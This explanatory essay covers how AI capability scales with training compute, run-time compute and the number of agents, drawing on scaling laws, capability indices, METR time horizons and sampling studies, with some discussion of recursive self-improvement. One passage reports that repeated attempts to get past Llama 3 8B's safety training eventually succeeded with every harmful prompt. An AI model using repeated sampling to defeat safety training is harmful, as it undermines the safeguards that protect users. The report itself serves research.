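# How intelligence scales with compute and with the number of agents, and whether one AI system can outscale human groups

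## What does it mean for intelligence to scale faster or slower than its inputs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get better with more computation, and groups of people usually get better at hard problems when more people join, but neither improves in proportion to its inputs. Ten times the computation might make an AI only a little better, and ten times the people might make a group only a little better. Which of the two improves more affects whether one AI system could outperform a large company or research field, whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement, and how much hardware someone would need to build a dangerous system.

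Economists describe the relation between input and output as returns. Returns are linear if doubling the input doubles the output, sublinear if the output less than doubles, and superlinear if it more than doubles. Often one number is enough to describe the curve. If output is proportional to input raised to the power *a*, *a* is the returns exponent. At *a* = 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by only 10. At *a* = 1, returns are linear. At *a* = 1.15, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 2.22, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 200.

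A system with a lower exponent can still increase its output faster if its input grows fast enough. In an invented example, a human group has an exponent of 0.5 and grows by 5% a year, while an AI system has an exponent of 0.2 and its computation grows tenfold each year. The group's output rises by about 2.5% a year and the AI's by about 58%.

### What goes in

Compute is an amount of computation, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed.) Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Run-time compute is what the finished model uses on each task, so a model that reasons for longer, or attempts a problem a hundred times, uses more of it. Developers can also run more copies at once. Each running copy is an instance, and an instance that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor is an agent. Training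 compute, run-time compute and the number of agents each have their own returns, so a curve measured for one is little help in predicting the others. A human organisation can hire more people or give them more time, but it has no equivalent of training a larger model.

Better algorithms let the same hardware achieve more, so researchers use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates yearly growth factors of about 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. All the factors are uncertain, and the report also cites an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the total. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion,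 so for every instance running today, there could be more instances than there are people.

That prospect makes the phrase "one AI system" ambiguous, because it can mean a single running instance or many copies of one model working toward the same goal. The claim that one system could outperform a large company is much stronger if it refers to a single instance. Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence, roughly, as a system more capable than large human organisations, and they include large collectives of agents as one route to it.

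### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, a level that output never passes. If every tenfold increase in compute adds one point to a score, each point takes ten times as much extra compute as the last, but the score can keep rising without limit. If the first tenfold increase adds one point, the next half a point, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain never reaches two points. Both curves look flat after a while, and people easily mistake one for the other.

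The difference has already overturned one forecast. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that models on small budgets would approach the performance of the best ones, even if the richest companies kept increasing their compute exponentially faster. They mainly measured prediction error, meaning how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. This error falls towards a floor, so cheap and expensive models end up with similar errors.

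A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues showed that this conclusion depended heavily on the measure used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proved that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling. On a measure without one, when growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extremely slow, since going from 10^10 to 10^20 operations raises the double logarithm (in base 10) only from 1 to 1.3.

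Chess and similar games show how close the two kinds of measure can be. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap smartphone already beats any human champion, so more compute no longer raises the win rate against humans. But players can also be scored by strength, so that a player of strength 99 beats a player of strength 1 in 99 games out of 100. Raising the stronger player's score to 999 lifts the win rate only to 99.9%, and in a game without draws, strength could rise indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues give a more practical example of two engineers who use AI to write software. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch, so the benefit stops growing at perfect accuracy. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task, so the benefit has no such limit.

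### The answer depends on the scale

Calling returns to compute "sublinear" is meaningful only once we specify how output is measured. Squaring a positive score, taking its logarithm or using it as an exponent keeps AI systems in the same order but changes the distances between them. Suppose 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute yield scores of 1, 2 and 3, so returns are logarithmic. If we replace each score *s* with 10 to the power *s*, the scores become 10, 100 and 1,000, which is exactly linear in compute. If we use 100 to the power *s* instead, the scores grow with the square of compute, so the returns exponent is 2.

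This happens with real data too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, into a single capability score for each model. The best models' scores rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers then compared the scores with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI can do on its own. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The two measures fitted the formula

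time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability score − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Putting four of the published scores into the formula gives these task lengths:

| Model | Capability score | Task length from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1-high | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
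| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 3 hours |

From one row to the next, the score rises by about a third of a unit, while the task length grows three- to fourfold. The same models therefore seem to improve steadily on a chart of scores but explosively on a chart of task lengths. This relationship seems to hold for newer models as well. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that a capability index Anthropic builds from public and internal tests predicts the logarithm of task length with an R² above 0.99.

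Whether returns to compute are sublinear or superlinear depends on the measure of input as well as the measure of output. The capability score has tended to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, a pattern that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as close to log-linear across many orders of magnitude. Task length grows exponentially with the score, so it should grow as a power of compute, with its own returns exponent. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies task length by 7.6. If the input is effective compute, which grows tenfold a year, the exponent is roughly 0.88, which is sublinear. If the input is the physical compute of the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year, the exponent is roughly 1.46, which is superlinear because it includes the gains from better algorithms. Neither figure is a clean estimate,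 because some of the yearly gain also came from models that reason for longer at run time.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale shows the true growth of capability. A capability index gets its units from an assumed S-shaped curve that converts test scores into capability. Going from 27% to 50% on a test counts as one unit because of that curve, and other curves fit the data about as well. Measuring capability by task length has a different problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to task length, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The essay argues that this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so the steep growth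 in task length may reflect how humans work more than how AI improves.

This is a strong objection to statements about capability in general, but a weaker one to narrower statements. Hours of work are a real quantity, and a customer may well care whether an AI can finish a job that takes a person three hours or only one that takes four minutes. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes an index built with Ho and colleagues' method, makes a similar concession. It intends equal steps on the index to be equally impressive, but says that other things people care about need not scale linearly with it. The essay settles on economic value as perhaps the least bad summary, although task length is only loosely linked to value.

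Task length is also an imprecise measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of task length changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so growth rates are safer to use than absolute figures. METR staff report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

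Most of the evidence on returns uses one of six outputs, and they differ in whether they can run out.

| Output | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | How badly a model guesses the next piece of text | Falls towards a floor |
| Capability index | One score from many benchmarks | None, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary |
| Task length | Human working time of the tasks a system can complete | None |
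| Problems solved | Correct answers on a fixed set | The whole set |
| Win rate | Share of contests won | 100% |
| Research progress | Discoveries, or gains in efficiency | None known |

### The question in 2013

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) turned this into a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more capable a system becomes when it uses its thinking to develop better hardware and algorithms. The debate took this form in April 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, announced the technical report (*“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, 2013).

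Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor gives rise to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In AI, this corresponds to linear gains in performance requiring exponentially more computing power, so that an amount of work *w* improves the system by only log(*w*). Reinvesting the gain then adds almost nothing. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second 6.915, and later rounds barely more. A *k* slightly above 1 corresponds to steady exponential growth, like that of the world economy, and a *k* far above 1 to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky defended the explosive case, partly with an argument from the evolution of the human brain.

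The same report discussed how well human groups scale, using as its main example a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a World Team over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but not nearly in proportion to its size. Yudkowsky took this, along with the slow progress of science despite ever more scientists, as a sign that human groups scale very poorly. The most likely causes seemed to be human institutions and how slowly speech conveys information, which might not limit a single AI that expands onto more hardware. The game is weaker evidence than it first appears because most of the voters were not strong players and, as Yudkowsky later added, Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions.

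One reader asked whether, if groups of up to about five people scale well and larger ones add less and less, an AI must exceed the intelligence of the largest human group before it can take over its own improvement. Until then, the reader reasoned, humans would do most of the improving. But poor returns for humans also make the largest group easier to match. With an exponent of 0.5, an organisation of 10,000 people produces only 100 times as much as one person. The AI also doesn't have to be a single instance, since Yudkowsky chose the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. A developer could run 10,000 copies of a model as good as one member of the organisation, but if the copies get in each other's way as much as people do, they too will produce only 100 times as much as one.

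## How much more capable does extra training compute make a model?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. Its prediction error falls as training compute grows, and this is the best-measured gain in AI.

### Prediction error

Researchers score each prediction by the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A model that guessed blindly among 20 equally likely tokens would have an error of about 3, and one that guessed among 400 would have an error of about 6. Over a wide range of compute *C*, the error *L* follows a formula that the field calls a scaling law:

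L = E + A × C^(−α)

*E* is the irreducible error, which comes from unpredictability in the text itself. For example, no amount of training compute would let a model reliably predict which surname a novelist will choose for a minor character. The second term is the reducible error, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a law with no floor and an exponent α of about 0.05, which means that halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the most from their compute when they increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The DeepMind law has a floor, and Fogelson and colleagues calculate from it that halving the reducible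 error takes about 90 times as much compute, which implies an α of about 0.15.

| Fit | α | Fall in reducible error from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 2022 | 0.15 | 30% | about 90 times |

Most of the difference comes from the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model's error is 2.1, so that 0.4 is reducible. Multiplying compute by 90 lowers the error to 1.9, and multiplying it by 90 again lowers it to 1.8. The reducible part has halved twice, but the total error has fallen by only 14%. A law without a floor needs a very small exponent to fit this slow fall. With or without a floor, returns to compute are heavily sublinear.

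### The scaling paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares these figures with what people noticed when they used the models. GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3. Each step took about 70 times as much compute, which on the 2020 fit cuts the error by only 19%. Defining accuracy as the reciprocal of error, Ord also calculates that the compute needed grows with the 20th power of accuracy, the data with the 11th and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that steeply.

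Better algorithms don't change the ratio between the compute needed for one level of error and the next. If they make training three times as efficient, every level takes a third as much compute. Ord thinks the 2022 results look even worse, because the error curve flattens on a chart where a pure power law would be a straight line. But a floor of irreducible error would produce the same bend, so the bend is weak evidence that the reducible error has become harder to cut.

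Ord argues that the scaling laws impressed the people who ran AI companies because there was a lot of room to spend more. A rich company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits, such as replacing much of human labour, could justify the cost. Accuracy improved slowly with compute, but predictably. Financial returns might also grow faster than accuracy, perhaps even faster than compute.

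The 20th power also depends on Ord's choice of scale. In the 2020 data, a millionfold increase in compute reduced the error from 6 to 3. By Ord's measure, accuracy doubled. But at an error of 6, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 400 equally likely tokens, and at 3, among about 20. Prediction error reliably predicts the next model's prediction error, but it is a poor guide to how useful that model will be.

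### From benchmarks to a capability index

Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about. On a typical benchmark, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. This S-shape is clearest when researchers plot scores against the logarithm of compute. One benchmark therefore covers only a limited range of ability. To cover a longer range, Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

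The method gives each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−s × (c − d)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a steep slope means that scores climb quickly around that point. A computer then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the known results at once. Two models need not have taken the same test. If the first shares a benchmark with a third model, and the third shares another with the second, the chain puts all three on one scale.

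This procedure doesn't use training compute, so the index's nearly logarithmic relation to compute is a real finding. Fogelson and colleagues suggest it arises because, when a model makes few mistakes, its error rate on a benchmark is roughly proportional to its reducible prediction error. Each 90-fold increase in compute then halves the model's mistakes, and going from 90% to 99% correct would take about three million times the compute. An index that rises by one step each time mistakes halve would therefore rise with the logarithm of compute.

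Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on the public version of the index. Those two models are about 0.68 units apart on Ho and colleagues' original scale, where the best models gained 0.55 units a year, or about 16 points on the public index. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, so a tenfold increase corresponds to about 16 points. Physical compute alone grew about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase took 20 months. The best models gained about 27 points in that time, but better algorithms supplied part of that gain.

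Newer models have continued to score higher. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. Its overall score is 16 points higher than GPT-5's. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling in task length, so 16 points would mean tasks about nine times as long.

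### What a factor of ten buys in human terms

IQ tests, some of which also use item response theory, offer one way to translate the logarithm into something more familiar. On average, people's chance of answering a given question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. On a typical benchmark, AI systems show the same rise over about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Matching the two curves gives a rough conversion of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At 50 points, hardware that doubles in speed every two years would by itself add about 7 points a year, and going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases.

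But the way people design benchmarks may produce the curve. Designers rarely publish a test that current models already pass, and they choose questions so that the test will stay useful for a while. Scores on any fixed test also have less room to rise as they approach 100%. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. Defenders of the logarithmic scale reply that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width on that scale, but lopsided and enormously varied in width on a linear one. This is a fair reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, but it gives less support to the figure of 50, because the width of a benchmark's curve depends partly on how wide a range of difficulty its designers chose.

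More direct evidence suggests a lower figure. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models IQ questions that are not online, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Since effective compute grows about tenfold a year, that is also the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute. This could be an underestimate, because some questions are much harder for AI than for people, which spreads the rise in scores over a longer period. Very high scores are also hard to interpret. By the usual definition, we would expect only about one person in eight billion to have an IQ as high as 195, so there is no human example to give meaning to an IQ of 300.

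An IQ gain of 15 to 20 points is 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people differ from one another. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* arrives at a similar figure from other evidence. On exams with known human results, GPT-4, which had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, beat it by between 0.5 standard deviations (on the SAT, a college entrance test) and 1.9 (on a calculus exam). Two other comparisons give higher estimates. Brain size and IQ among humans suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per factor of ten, but this extrapolates to brains ten times as large from a weak correlation among brains that differ in size by perhaps 12%. The Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4, but this is based mostly on progress within a single training run, which can overstate the rate of improvement.

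Redwood Research's overall guess is that, for AI that already matches top professionals, ten times as much training compute would allow three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. In a profession of two million people, that improvement in quality would move someone from the middle to about 230,000th place, and someone in 2,700th place to about 27th. Only the gains in speed and quality help a single instance.

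### Task length and its returns exponent

Task length can be used to measure gains in quality without considering how rare they are among people. METR pays professionals, mostly with several years of experience, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the tasks to AI agents and fits an S-curve to their success rate against the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Success can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes jobs that a team could easily divide up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

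The growth rate depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that task length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports a doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on METR's earlier set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports growth of about tenfold a year since 2024. In November 2026, METR updated its chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original trend as a doubling every four months and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

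We calculate a returns exponent from a trend like this by dividing the logarithm of the yearly growth in task length by the logarithm of the yearly growth in compute. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year. The exponent is then log 8 / log 4 = 1.5 with physical compute, which grows fourfold a year, and log 8 / log 10 ≈ 0.9 with effective compute, which grows tenfold.

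| Trend in task length | Yearly growth | Exponent, physical compute (4 times a year) | Exponent, effective compute (10 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.6 times | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Doubling every four months | 8 times | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Tenfold a year | 10 times | 1.66 | 1.00 |

Returns are superlinear when task length doubles faster than compute. Physical compute doubles every six months and effective compute about every 110 days, so if task length doubles at a rate between those two, returns are superlinear in physical compute but sublinear in effective compute. Using Ho and colleagues' higher estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, lowers the effective-compute exponent for a four-month doubling of task length from 0.90 to 0.67.

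The effective-compute exponent is the better guide for someone who buys ten times as many chips and trains with today's algorithms. With an exponent of 0.9, that buyer would get a model that can handle tasks about eight times as long. The physical exponent is useful for forecasting only if algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

### Why a trend over time does not isolate compute

Both exponents come from trends over time, not from experiments. In a clean experiment, researchers would train a series of models with the same methods and different amounts of compute, then measure how long a task each could complete. Between 2019 and 2026, developers changed their data, training methods, run-time compute and the tools they gave their agents, as well as training compute. An analyst who divides the growth in capability by the growth in one input attributes the effects of all these changes to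 that input.

AI has become one of these other inputs. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If the doubling time of task length halved from four months to two while hardware grew at the same rate, the exponent on physical compute would rise from 1.5 to 3, even though an extra chip added no more capability than before. METR's estimate of the speed-up is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at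 Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Task length is also an uneven measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 may therefore have required little improvement in capability, while growth by the same multiple later, from minutes to hours, would represent more. METR also warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tests had too few tasks of that length.

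Models' time horizons appear much shorter on the tasks people do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) points out that projecting from capability scores to METR's measure gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while data from work inside OpenAI and Google implied about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. A constant ratio between the two measures would also leave the returns exponent unchanged, since dividing every task length by 100 doesn't alter its growth rate. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, which matters more for the exponent. Those few months are too short to establish a different trend, but the slower growth is a reason not to assume that the exponents in the table apply to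 ordinary work.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

A growing share of training compute goes into reinforcement learning instead of text prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for this training. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying that compute by about the same factor, much as with older methods.

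Redwood Research finds a similar pattern when it measures models against the spread of human performance. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the one before in both competitive programming and mathematics. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Redwood Research considers a similar gap between o1-preview and o1 plausible. One standard deviation per tenfold increase is close to the figure from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that reinforcement learning gave developers another way to use compute but did not make each increase much more effective. However, three models from one company are limited evidence, and some of their gains probably came from better algorithms and data.

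Longer tasks may not reduce the returns to extra compute, even though the model has to act for longer before it learns whether it succeeded. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), Hilton and colleagues found in 2023 that longer tasks changed the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. If that holds for today's agents, training on longer tasks takes more compute to reach any given level of performance, but a tenfold increase in compute brings the same proportional benefit as on shorter tasks.

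Large increases in reinforcement learning have not produced sudden leaps in capability. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a time horizon of a little over two hours, though there had been reasonable arguments that these increases might bring it to eight hours by then. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 before, so progress sped up, but not dramatically.

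Some of this extra speed may have been temporary. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes half the budget, the same increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizable share of spending. The exponential trend in METR's November 2026 update does not yet clearly show this slowdown.

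The gains have also been largest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Success at choosing a research direction is harder to define and can take months to confirm, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. METR's update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

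## How much does a single system gain from more computation while it works?

OpenAI also published a chart of o1's accuracy against run-time compute, which Forethought's essay reproduces. As with training, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

A single system can use run-time compute to reason for longer in one sequence, with each step building on the last, or to make many separate attempts and keep the best. Researchers usually measure both in tokens, because a given model performs roughly the same number of operations for each token.

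### Many separate attempts

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. The chance of failure on any single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

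A benchmark contains many problems, and some are far harder than others. In an invented example, a quarter of the problems have a *p* of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. The formula then gives these averages:

| Attempts per problem | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

Beyond 10 attempts, each tenfold increase solves roughly another quarter of the problems, because it is enough to solve one more group. The share of the whole set solved therefore grows logarithmically with the number of attempts, even though progress on each problem is exponential.

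Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After *k* attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose chance of success per attempt, *p*, is well above 1/k, so most of the unsolved ones have a lower *p*. If the share of problems with a *p* below any small value *x* is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b). When *b* is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the unsolved share. The researchers also proved that a power law appears only if the problem set has such a tail of very hard problems. Consistent with this, when attackers tried repeatedly to get past the safety training of Llama 3 8B, every harmful prompt eventually worked, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

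In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of a tiny model, Pythia-160M, rose from 0.27% to 57%. On real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts per bug by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

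Extending such curves beyond the number of attempts researchers made is risky. A problem that a model fails 100 times might have a *p* of 0.1% or zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding problems to the benchmark doesn't remove this uncertainty, because many curves fit the same counts of successes.

### Extra attempts need a checker

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts contains a correct answer, but someone still has to find that answer. This is easy in formal mathematics, where a program such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so finding one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is as good as getting it right the first time.

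Without a checker, most of the gain can disappear. On mathematics problems written in ordinary language, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they selected answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores answers, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote chooses the most common answer, so a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts never wins. Extra votes also tend to repeat one another. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) fitted a formula to a small model's answers on arithmetic problems. By that formula, 30 separate answers contain only about as much variety as five independent ones.

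Even a fairly good checker limits how accurate a system can get by making more attempts, a result that *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits to Stroebl and colleagues. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones. An accepted answer therefore has a 17% chance of being correct, and making a million attempts doesn't raise that chance.

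Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in their set of software faults had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In a set of programming contests, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

A model can also use compute to check its own work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a fit in which the best number of solutions grows as compute to the power 0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as compute to the power 0.39. With 100 times the compute, a model would then do best to write about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about 6 times as often. But repeating a check doesn't fix a weak checker. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote eight solutions to each of a set of hard programming problems.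 Going from one check per solution to eight raised its score from 43% to 48%, though at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 54% of the problems.

Much valuable work has no automatic checker like Lean. No program can quickly confirm that a business strategy is sound or that a research question is worth a year's effort, so if a system generates a thousand proposals, someone still has to read them all. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that more of it can be checked. Even then, the checker would confirm only that a theorem follows and could not judge whether it is important.

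### Longer reasoning in sequence

A model can learn from its mistakes if it revises its earlier work instead of starting over. In the programming experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a model write a solution, check it and revise it up to 16 times. Its score rose from 34% at 60,000 tokens to 49% at 160,000, then leveled off at 55% near 500,000. Separate attempts scored only 45% at 160,000 tokens. Running 16 of the revising sequences side by side and picking the best solution raised the score to 61%, but this took 7.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many as a single sequence needed to reach 55%.

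The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured similar curves for leading models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, giving them far more tokens than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token limit to the highest one tested.

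| Benchmark | Type of work | Increase in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
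| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is partly due to a small increase in tokens, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The plateau is clearest on HealthBench, where using about 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

These scores are also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it, so a checker helps with sequential work too.

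Dividing the tokens among ten shorter runs raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models generally benefited less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

### Longer tasks and diminishing returns

On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Part of this apparent steep decline in returns arises because longer tasks take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a person also needs about twice as much paid time for a task twice as long, which isn't considered a failure to scale.

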